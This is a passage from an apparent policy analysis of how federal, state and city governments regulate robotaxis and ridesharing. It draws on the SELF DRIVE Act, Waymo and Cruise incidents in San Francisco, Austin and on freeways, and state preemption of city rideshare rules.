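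That protection applies only against the new paragraph. The older rule about identical standards would still apply, and so would obstacle preemption. Lawsuits could also be preempted. The bill repeats the savings clause for common-law liability, but *Geier* allowed preemption despite such a clause. A developer could argue that Congress chose safety cases to let companies find their own designs, and that a jury should not second-guess them. Under *Williamson*, the developer would need evidence that this freedom was an aim of the law, and Latta's description of the bill as "nimble" would be weak evidence.

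One less prominent provision would move a local decision to the federal government. The Secretary of Transportation could let companies carry paying passengers in vehicles they are still testing, and could limit the number of vehicles or their mileage "on a jurisdiction-by-jurisdiction basis". A federal official could therefore cap a test fleet in a particular city even though the city's own council could not.

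On 10 February 2026 a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), opponents objected mainly that the bill preempted state and local rules and had weak requirements for reporting data. Supporters argued that driverless cars would reduce crashes and give older and disabled people more freedom to travel. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, said other countries were racing ahead and America needed national standards to lead.

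Cain's argument supports a federal standard, but it does not show that the standard must also be a ceiling or that preemption should begin before the standard exists. A stronger argument is that a state could otherwise keep out a car that NHTSA considers safe, which would also affect people in other states by reducing production and slowing improvement. Delaying the sales clause until NHTSA had reviewed a company's safety case would address most of that concern. Dingell still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

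### Driverless trucks, and where the bills stand

The same subcommittee also considered a separate bill that day, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which contains almost none of the SELF DRIVE Act. The full Energy and Commerce Committee has approved it, but Peters, Fischer and Little found no major provisions on autonomous vehicles in it (*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). It would, however, change the exemption process, which matters to any company whose cars lack a steering wheel. An exemption currently covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and a January draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would have raised this to 90,000. A staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026), describes "significant reforms" to exemptions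 in Guthrie's bill but gives no number.

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. The section covers vehicles weighing at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, which leaves out most robotaxis. Manufacturers would have to certify, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This test is more definite than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable risk" because regulators would have a human-driven truck to compare it with. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human on board, and remote drivers would have to be in the United States. The manufacturer of a fully driverless truck would normally take on the legal duties of its driver.

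Its preemption is much milder. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the Department of Transportation already has a power over state truck safety rules, which the bill would extend to driverless trucks. The department can set aside a state rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation, or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The department has to make this finding itself, so a company cannot go straight to court with the claim. The department has seldom used this power. Its best-known use, in 2018, displaced California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. In effect, the federal rule would be a floor, but the department could make it a ceiling by setting aside stricter state rules one at a time.

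| Bill | What it covers | Effect on state and city rules | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Automated vehicles generally | Ends sales bans and crash reporting to states and cities; keeps traffic and congestion rules | Subcommittee, 12–11, February 2026 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | NHTSA's programmes, recalls and exemptions | No major provisions on driverless cars | Approved by full committee |
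| BUILD America 250 Act | Roads, transit and rail, with rules for driverless trucks | Lets the Department of Transportation set aside stricter state truck rules case by case | Committee, 62–2, May 2026 |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Guthrie had hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the main transport bill before the existing programmes expired on 30 September, but Peters and colleagues report that his committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it in June. Congress instead extended the programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The senator who chairs one of the responsible committees now wants to extend them again, to September 2027 (Planetizen, 2026, *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout*).

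Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control the House. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, writes that the full House never debated the BUILD America 250 Act. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the transport committee, wants to use that bill as a starting point next year, so the truck rules have a fair chance of returning. The SELF DRIVE Act's preemption clause is less likely to return if many in the new majority share Dingell's objections.

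### Texas

While Congress has delayed, states have made the main decisions about whether driverless cars may operate, and Texas and California have taken very different approaches.

In 2017 Texas passed Senate Bill 2205, which barred cities and state agencies from imposing any franchise or other regulation related to the operation of automated vehicles. A company could put a driverless car on the road without approval from any Texas official if the car could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and was registered and insured. This was close to preemption without a standard, since the law took away cities' power to act without giving it to a state regulator.

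Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, filled part of that gap but did not give cities their power back. Companies that run driverless vehicles commercially now need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it if the vehicles endanger the public. They must also give the state a plan with instructions for first responders on how to reach the company's staff and move a disabled car.

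Police in Austin can still enforce the ordinary traffic code. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for that purpose, so police can ticket the owner. They can also remove a car that blocks a road, as they could any other. The city can collect complaints and pass them to the state. But it cannot set a 10-minute deadline for driverless cars, cap the fleet, or keep robotaxis away from the streets around a hospital at certain hours. The savings clause in the SELF DRIVE Act would not change this, since the bar on city rules comes from state law.

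### California

California requires a company to get a permit before it puts a self-driving car on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Either agency can refuse a permit, attach conditions to it, or suspend it.

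California cities have little more formal power over self-driving cars than Texas cities do. The state's vehicle code applies uniformly statewide, and local governments may regulate traffic only where the code allows it. The state constitution also forbids cities to regulate matters that the legislature has given to the Public Utilities Commission. A 2024 bill that would have given cities some authority over robotaxis failed. A city may protest a company's permit application to the commission, but the commission decides.

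For years, police in California could put a parking ticket on an empty car but could not ticket it for a moving violation, because those tickets go to the driver. Texas had solved this problem in its statute. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and in force since July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice itself carries no fine, but it goes to the DMV, which can use it as evidence when it decides what to do about the company's permit. The state therefore decides on the penalty for harms that local police record.

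The same law gives local emergency services a more immediate power. Officials dealing with a fire or a crash can send the company an electronic message marking off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The city only has to know where the emergency is, so it needs no software expertise. The message does not help with a car that has broken down and cannot move.

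The DMV's newest rules, from 2026, put these duties into practice and open California to heavy driverless trucks. They also let the department restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed when it finds a problem. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a permit over a few blocked streets, so these lesser penalties make it more likely that repeated notices from one city will have some result. The city still cannot compel the department to act. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that in July 2026 San Francisco was also taking its complaints to the federal government.

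## When robotaxis caused trouble, who noticed and who could act?

San Francisco's 2026 complaints to Washington date back to 2022, when Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were starting to run driverless cars there. Between 29 May and 31 December of that year, people reported 92 unplanned stops to the city. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) describes cars that blocked lanes, caused rear-end collisions and forced other drivers to swerve into bike lanes and crosswalks.

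### Blocked fire crews in San Francisco

The most worrying cases involved the fire department. One Cruise car obstructed a fire vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire, and another ran over a hose that firefighters were using. A car that drives over a full hose can burst it and cut off the water. If the hose is empty, the car can drag it and sweep firefighters off their feet.

Crews wrote up these encounters on a form for "unusual occurrences". In January 2023, a reviewer commented on one report that the incident should be grounds for stopping the programme (San Francisco Fire Department, 2023). By June the department had renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 55 of them by 7 August. The city's wider log, which included erratic driving and stops that blocked buses, recorded almost 600 incidents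 between June 2022 and June 2023.

City officials did not know the total number of stops. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, told state regulators that the companies did not disclose it and that the city's count of 600 was probably a fraction of it. The log depended on people choosing to report stops, so some of the rise in 2023 may reflect public irritation as well as larger fleets. The fire department's 55 reports were also few compared with its workload, since its busiest engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year. Nicholson was concerned about the rare call on which a delay matters, because a fire can double in size in one minute.

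The California Public Utilities Commission held the power to act. On 16 December 2022 Cruise asked it for permission to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no cap on the fleet. The city protested in January and asked the commission to collect more data and expand the service in stages based on performance. In May the commission's draft decision acknowledged that driverless cars had interfered with emergency scenes and that this was hazardous, but recommended approval without conditions.

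At a hearing on 7 August, the companies gave the city figures it had repeatedly requested. Cruise testified that it had sent staff to retrieve a car 177 times and that this took 14 minutes on average, longer than the 10-minute deadline in the earlier example. The average was hard to interpret because the companies had decided for themselves what counted as a retrieval, leaving out cars they could move remotely. Cruise also didn't explain whether it measured from when the car stopped or from when staff realised someone would have to fetch it. Nicholson testified that some cars had interfered with fire scenes for 30 minutes. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, later described the problem as a 15-minute traffic delay that should be weighed against a "massive" public benefit.

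Three days after the hearing, the commission approved round-the-clock paid service for both companies, according to a news story republished by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021 and did not plan to withdraw from the vote, Mission Local reported. On 17 August a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire vehicle using its lights and siren, and the two collided.

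The city's application is advocacy, but the commission had conceded its central point. The commissioners knew about the blocked crews and still gave the companies what they asked for, so better information from the city would probably not have changed the vote.

A serious crash in October 2023 had more effect. A Cruise car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise later lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California Assembly analysis. Fire department officers had asked at the August hearing for a faster way to keep robotaxis out of emergency scenes, but California's two-minute rule did not take effect until July 2026, almost three years later. Under the new regulations, a company whose cars ignore an order to keep out can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations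 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Austin's school district had better evidence than San Francisco's firefighters, because cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. But the district started checking the footage for robotaxis only after an incident in another state.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove across the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off. The local television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists a media report as the source and no reports from the manufacturer. Staff thought earlier cases were likely because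 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to review its recordings, and by December the district had found 20 violations going back to the first week of classes in August. It had therefore held evidence of violations for weeks without knowing it.

Nobody could have worked out the cause from the bus videos, but Waymo explained it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to report defects to the agency. Waymo's software is designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and afterwards it sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting behind a stop arm as being in the school bus's way, so the car drove on. Waymo's engineers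 found this in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The local records don't fully fit this account. Waymo dates its first known case to 22 September, but Austin had cases from August, and Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May, which was before the faulty release existed. Some of the violations probably had another cause.

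On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, Community Impact (2025) reported. The district had counted 19 violations by then. Five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the new software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, although the update did not reach every car until the 17th.

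The district could only ask Waymo to stop, and its police chief, Wayne Sneed, told reporters that the company had "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Texas law let police write tickets, and Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations connected with the fault, but a company with a national fleet can afford 12 traffic tickets.

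The district's letter had more effect in Washington. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused service as requested and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and announced it three days later, while still refusing to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect with a plan to fix it, and a robotaxi's fix can be a software update. Waymo had already installed the update, so the recall mainly put the defect and the promised remedy on the federal record.

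The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent a prompt to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus while it was stopped.

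So the car passed the bus that morning because a person in another state made a mistake, and the software change in the December recall dealt with a different fault. The Austin district announced on 14 January that the fix had not worked, and it had confirmed 24 violations by the time Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) was published. The NTSB opened its inquiry on 23 January. NHTSA began a formal review of the recall on 9 November, almost ten months after the district's announcement. It found that most of the violations came after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

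### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's staff were the first to look into a different fault in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's chronology. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, with software meant to recognise construction zones better.

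An official in Phoenix or San Francisco would have seen only what happened in their own city. Waymo could compare the two cities within weeks, and it had a remedy ready about a month after the Bay Area events. But the remedy failed, and this time a state government intervened.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May events, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the agency's spokesperson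 pointing out that the new incidents happened despite them. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

California's DMV has no authority outside the state, but Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV's decision therefore made construction crews in three other states safer, and passengers there lost a service that their own officials had not objected to. On 30 November Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

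California could act in six days because it had issued a permit that it could change. The SELF DRIVE Act might weaken that power.

### What NHTSA sees

NHTSA learns quickly about crashes. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day. It filed the required report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation that day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act would give companies 30 days to report a crash.

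In Atlanta the car hit nobody, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the news. According to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, some of the school-bus incidents fall outside the crash-reporting order. To investigate them, staff had to ask for video of each one, the part played by remote workers, every citation from local authorities, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that refuses to answer faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, but NHTSA can use this power only if it knows there is something to ask about.

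The same gap exists for blocked streets. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Representative Trahan had this episode in mind when she asked for federal data on unexpected stops, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Investigators' time also limits what the agency can do. NHTSA gave the school-bus case and the Santa Monica case to the same investigator, and the same director approved both. This made sense because both cases concerned one company's software, and it doesn't show how many people the agency has. But a city with a complaint about Waymo in January 2026 was competing for the attention of someone who already had two open cases about the company.

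### Do cities know first?

Local people often see a harm first, but the governments they report to may be slow to recognise it, and sometimes the company knows before anyone else. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says it changed how it operates the fleet that same day. The whole fleet had new maps and tighter weather limits by that day, NHTSA (2026) noted when it acknowledged the recall, although Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

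| Trouble | Who raised it | First fix or restriction | Time from the first dated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Waymo | Waymo's weather limits | Same day |
| Freeway closures, November 2026 | State officials, helped by a motorist's video | California's freeway ban | 6 days |
| Freeway closures, April 2026 | Waymo | Waymo's own restrictions | At least 9 days |
| School buses, 2025 | A television station, then a school district | Waymo's software update | 44 days |
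| Blocked fire crews, from 2022 | Firefighters | California's two-minute rule | About four years |

The response was quickest when whoever raised the problem could also act on it. Waymo can change its fleet overnight, and the DMV can rewrite a permit. The firefighters and the school district had to persuade someone else to act, and those cases took longest. Their reports still mattered, because without Austin's cameras NHTSA would have had little evidence beyond Waymo's own claim that the school-bus remedy worked.

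Somebody noticed each of these cases, so they can't show how many harms went unrecorded in cities without bus cameras or a fire chief who kept count. They also leave out any faults that Waymo fixed before they caused trouble, and including those would make the company look better.

### Crashes avoided

The benefits of robotaxis are harder for a city to see than the harms, because nobody reports a crash that did not happen. Potter reports Waymo figures showing that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. By late 2025 the company was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. At that scale, a large fall in the crash rate would spare many people from injury, but a council that relies on complaints will underrate the cars.

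Waymo's crash figures would not include a patient's death if a stalled car delayed the ambulance, so comparing crash rates doesn't address the fire chief's complaint. The count of 55 blocked crews does reflect that problem, but it doesn't show whether the streets are more dangerous overall.

Waymo received its 12 school bus citations within 50 days, in which its cars drove about 14 million miles at the rate NHTSA estimated, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus, so it is more useful to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars were better than people at this after the November update. The five other drivers who passed the bus on 12 January make that claim easier to believe, though one morning on one street is weak evidence.

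The Austin district wanted Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day. If passengers had switched to human drivers, some of those drivers would also have passed buses, and some would have crashed. The district lacked the data needed to judge whether the pause would have protected children. Waymo had the data, but it also had a commercial reason to refuse. A state or federal official who could demand the data would have judged the request better than either.

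The safety record is a good argument against banning robotaxis from a city, but a poor one against the 10-minute rule. A company can clear its stalled cars and keep out of fire scenes without carrying fewer passengers, so the city keeps the safety benefit. The company does have to pay for the extra staff and equipment needed to reach stranded cars quickly.

California's freeway ban is a harder case because it does take the cars off the road, and human drivers will make some of those trips instead. Waymo's overall crash figures are weak evidence of whether that makes the trips more dangerous. The company began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, so most of the miles those figures cover were probably on slower streets.

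## What happened when states took ridesharing away from cities?

Uber and Lyft sought protection from city rules before robotaxi companies did. They asked state legislatures for it in the 2010s, when all their cars had human drivers, and most legislatures agreed. Enough time has passed to see what cities lost and what some states adopted in place of the city rules.

### Terms set by the state

American cities have traditionally regulated taxis, often limiting the number of cabs and setting fares. When Uber and Lyft began matching passengers with private drivers in 2012, it was unclear whether those rules applied. States settled the question by creating a new legal category, the transportation network company, with its own rules. Colorado passed the first such law in 2014, and 48 states had some legislation on the subject by June 2017, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's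 *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. A few of these laws dealt only with insurance, but most regulated the business as a whole.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100*, passed in 2017, is a fairly typical example. A ridesharing company must get a state permit, pay an annual fee and carry insurance. It must also check each driver against criminal databases every year and reject anyone convicted in the past seven years of offences such as drunk driving or theft. Cities may not tax the companies, license them, set their fares or impose "other requirements". Cities can still enforce traffic rules that treat ridesharing cars like any others, and airports may set some conditions and charge a fee.

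Around 2018 the labour law scholar Gali Racabi counted 42 states whose ridesharing laws preempted local rules. In *New report reveals extent of tech companies' state-by-state agenda*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, later counted 44 states with laws intended to block local rules on either the service or drivers' pay.

A few states left cities some power. Illinois set a floor, forbidding local governments only from being "less restrictive" than the state. New York exempted its large cities from preemption. Some other states let a city ban ridesharing but not otherwise regulate it, though few mayors would want a ban.

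The Texas law combines two of the designs from the stalled-car example. It sets a uniform standard for background checks, and it preempts local rules on drivers' pay and the number of cars without setting a state standard for either.

### Austin

In December 2015, Austin's council voted to require fingerprint checks for ridesharing drivers, as the city already did for taxi drivers. Uber and Lyft wanted to keep their own checks, which relied on names and documents. They argued that fingerprinting slowed driver recruitment and that fewer ridesharing cars would mean more drunk driving. A political committee they backed gathered signatures to put a repeal of the rule on the ballot as Proposition 1.

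The companies spent $8.6 million on their campaign, and their main opponent spent about $125,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?* The companies' spending would have covered fingerprint checks for 215,000 drivers at the usual price of $40 each. Voters rejected the proposition by 56% to 44% on 7 May 2016, and both companies shut down in the city two days later (CNNMoney, 2016). Turnout was about 17%, so fewer than one in ten eligible voters voted to keep the rule, based on figures in the Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016).

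Other companies moved in and accepted the fingerprint rule. One of them, the nonprofit RideAustin, provided 59,000 rides a week by May 2017. But Uber and Lyft still operated in the suburbs, and one resident complained to The Texas Tribune that people could ride from Georgetown into Austin but not back. One driver who had switched to RideAustin earned less than before, mainly because Lyft had paid bonuses.

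Uber and Lyft then used more than three dozen lobbyists to make their case to the state, according to Government Technology's *Texas Governor Signs Uber, Lyft Back into Austin*. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100 on 29 May 2017, and both apps were working in Austin again within hours. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017), Abbott said a "patchwork quilt" of local rules was driving businesses out of Texas. Austin's leaders replied that the legislature was overturning an election.

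RideAustin provided 22,000 rides in the week beginning 4 June, less than half its weekly total before the law, and a rival called Fare left the city. Many riders evidently preferred Uber and Lyft. But the two companies were offering large discounts at the time, so the figures don't show how much riders valued fingerprint checks.

Decker warned that a rich interest may face no opposition in a small city. In Austin, the companies outspent their main opponent almost 70 to one and lost, but got what they wanted from the state legislature a year later. Threatening to leave also puts more pressure on a city than on a state, since a company that leaves Austin can keep earning money in Dallas.

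Austin had no special knowledge about background checks, since a driver's criminal record is the same in every Texas city and state officials can judge fingerprinting as well as a city council can. Austin's argument for its own rule was that its voters wanted more protection than the legislature did and would accept fewer or slower rides to get it. The rule's drawbacks mostly affected people in Austin, but also suburban residents who needed a ride home and drivers who worked across city lines.

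The case for local control was stronger for the ordinance's data reporting rules, which got less attention. Austin had required extensive monthly reports of ride data, and House Bill 100 ended them. Under *Tex. Occ. Code Section 2402.154*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a city may now receive a company's data only if the company agrees. The law also forbids public bodies to disclose data provided under it without a court order or subpoena, so a city that got the data would have trouble sharing it with outside researchers.

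Since September 2025, Texas has applied the same ban on city regulation to firms that use an app to arrange deliveries from restaurants and shops. *HB 4215-Delivery Network Companies Currently Operating in Texas May Continue Operations* (2025), from the state's licensing department (TDLR), describes the new permit for these firms. A company whose app books robotaxi rides now also counts as a transportation network company, so a second state law bars Austin from regulating robotaxis.

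The legislature also made the background check a little stricter in 2025. The original law required companies to search the national sex offender website, and the current version, in the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies*, also requires a search of the state's own. A legislature can therefore raise a uniform standard, but for the eight years before this change, no Texas city could have required that search itself.

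### Lobbying and the taxi companies

*Uber State Interference* (2018), by the labour advocacy groups NELP and the Partnership for Working Families, is the fullest account of how the companies won these laws. It describes how Uber and Lyft persuaded the vast majority of states to override local rules within about four years, and calls the speed of the campaign unprecedented. Racabi found that 32 of the laws also dealt with whether drivers are employees, usually in ways that supported the companies' position that they are independent contractors.

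Free-market writers acknowledge the lobbying but blame the cities for it. According to the Mississippi Center for Public Policy, taxi interests around the country tried to use local government to keep out a new competitor, and Uber and Lyft went to the states in response. Glicksman and Levy accept this kind of local protectionism as a reason for a ceiling, and the charge is plausible wherever a city limited the number of cars or fixed fares.

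The argument is less convincing about Austin's fingerprint rule, which treated cab and ridesharing drivers alike and which voters had upheld. But even an equal rule can favour incumbents. A check that costs $40 and delays a driver's first day matters more to someone who wants to drive a few hours a week than to a full-time cab driver. A critic quoted by the Institute for Justice (2016), a libertarian law firm, had no objection to fingerprinting but thought Austin had chosen rules that it knew would make the companies leave. The same article noted that Houston and New York City also required fingerprints. Uber was operating in both cities, so it could do business under such a rule, although Lyft had left Houston over it in 2014.

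Concern about cities protecting taxi companies explains only part of what the states did. Texas barred cities from capping the number of cars, fixing fares, collecting trip data, or charging for the use of their streets. A legislature worried about taxi lobbies could have barred only the caps and fixed fares.

The Information reported that by the time cities began to respond to the traffic that ridesharing companies were partly causing, more than 40 state legislatures had already passed laws protecting the companies from many local rules. Oregon was an exception. While its legislature was considering a bill to preempt Portland's rules, it came out that Uber had used software to hide from city regulators by showing them cars that did not exist and cancelling rides with real drivers. Portland opened an investigation, and the disclosure in effect killed the bill, according to Mobility Lab.

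### Minnesota and Washington State

Minnesota also took the power away from its cities, but it gave drivers a pay minimum in exchange. Minneapolis had passed its own pay ordinance, and in May 2024 Governor Tim Walz pressed legislators to find a compromise. The legislature set a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute while a passenger is in the car, and the Minneapolis ordinance never took effect. The legislature chose the rates so that drivers in Minneapolis and St. Paul would earn Minneapolis's minimum wage after expenses, according to Route Fifty's *Drivers score win against Uber and Lyft in Minnesota* (2024).

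The Minnesota Legislature's *Transportation Network Companies* lets companies pay drivers more than the state minimum but bars cities from requiring it. It also gives drivers the right to appeal when a company locks them out of its app, and requires the company to pay an independent group to help them.

Washington State passed the first statewide pay minimum for rideshare drivers in 2022. Many of its cities, counties and airports already had their own rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Labor preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. Washington's minimum is higher in Seattle than in the rest of the state. The table applies each rate to a five-mile, 15-minute trip. The Washington figures come from News From The States (2024), and the 2027 rates come from the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2026).

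| Place | Per mile | Per minute | Minimum pay for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, until the end of 2026 | $1.28 | $0.31 | $11.05 |
| Minnesota, from January 2027 | $1.33 | $0.32 | $11.45 |
| Washington State outside Seattle, 2024 | $1.31 | $0.38 | $12.25 |
| Seattle, 2024 | $1.55 | $0.66 | $17.65 |

A driver in Seattle was therefore owed 44% more than a driver elsewhere in the state for the same trip. Washington's example shows that a state can displace city rules and still allow for differences between cities by writing those differences into its own law.

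Minnesota's law will adjust drivers' minimum pay every year, as the state does with its ordinary minimum wage. This partly answers Buzbee's worry that a central standard goes out of date, but other changes need a new law. A 2026 bill, for example, proposed collective bargaining rights for drivers.

The state had better evidence than the city when it chose its rate. Walz had ordered a study, and the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2024) published an analysis of more than 18 million rides and a survey of more than 1,800 drivers. Minneapolis's report relied heavily on a study of Seattle by the economists Parrott and Reich, who later wrote the state's study too. Reich told News From The States that the Seattle figures reflected drivers' expenses there and benefits that local officials had chosen, and that the companies' business had changed since 2020.

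This fits Esty's argument about expertise, but the state could have shared its findings without preempting the city. The Minneapolis council could then have used the state's study to decide for itself how much more than the minimum wage a driver should earn.

Minnesota also left its cities few ways to check whether companies obey the law. Only the state can enforce the pay rules, although driver advocates wanted a right to sue and some council members wanted the city to have enforcement power too. Cities may not require companies to hand over data on matters the law covers. A city may revoke a company's licence for breaking the state law, and the state may share data from its compliance orders for that purpose. But revoking a licence would leave the city's passengers without that company's rides, so a council is unlikely to do it over a few weeks of underpayment.

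### New York City

New York City could make its own rules because the state had exempted large cities. In 2017 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission required ridesharing companies to report the trip information that taxis already reported, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Rides Do Lyft and Uber Give Per Day?* The commission later used trip data to write a minimum pay standard for drivers.

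Trip data matter for a pay rule because drivers aren't paid for much of their driving. By one estimate, ridesharing cars drove about half of their miles without a passenger in New York, compared with 20% in San Francisco. If running a car costs 50 cents a mile, a driver in New York would need $1 for each mile with a passenger just to cover that cost, while a driver in San Francisco would need about 63 cents. A city that copied another city's rate without knowing its own share of empty miles could get the rate badly wrong.

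A city with trip data could still reach the wrong conclusion. In 2016 the mayor's office used the city's traffic model and trip records to conclude that ridesharing had not caused the recent rise in congestion. It assumed that most of the rides replaced taxi trips. A later study of trip data found the opposite. The city's early mistake was easier to find because the city kept collecting records.

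New York City's rules did not drive the companies away. Ridesharing carried as many passengers as yellow cabs in 2016, and its ridership had been doubling every year, even with fingerprint checks. But New York is an unusually valuable market, and a company might accept rules there that it would reject in a smaller one.

### San Francisco's traffic

San Francisco had as much reason as New York to want trip data, but it had no power to demand it. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates ridesharing throughout the state and receives the companies' reports. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which manages the city's congestion, asked the commission and the companies for the data, and all of them declined, according to SFCTA (2017).

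So the agency turned to researchers at Northeastern University, who had found a way to collect data from the apps. Cooper, Castiglione and colleagues describe the work in *Profiling Transport Network Company Activity using Big Data*. The apps show customers the available cars nearby, and for six weeks in late 2016 the researchers recorded the positions of those cars every five seconds. When a car vanished, its driver had probably accepted a ride, and when it reappeared, the ride had ended. From this they estimated that Uber and Lyft made more than 170,000 trips within the city on a typical weekday, about 12 times as many as taxis.

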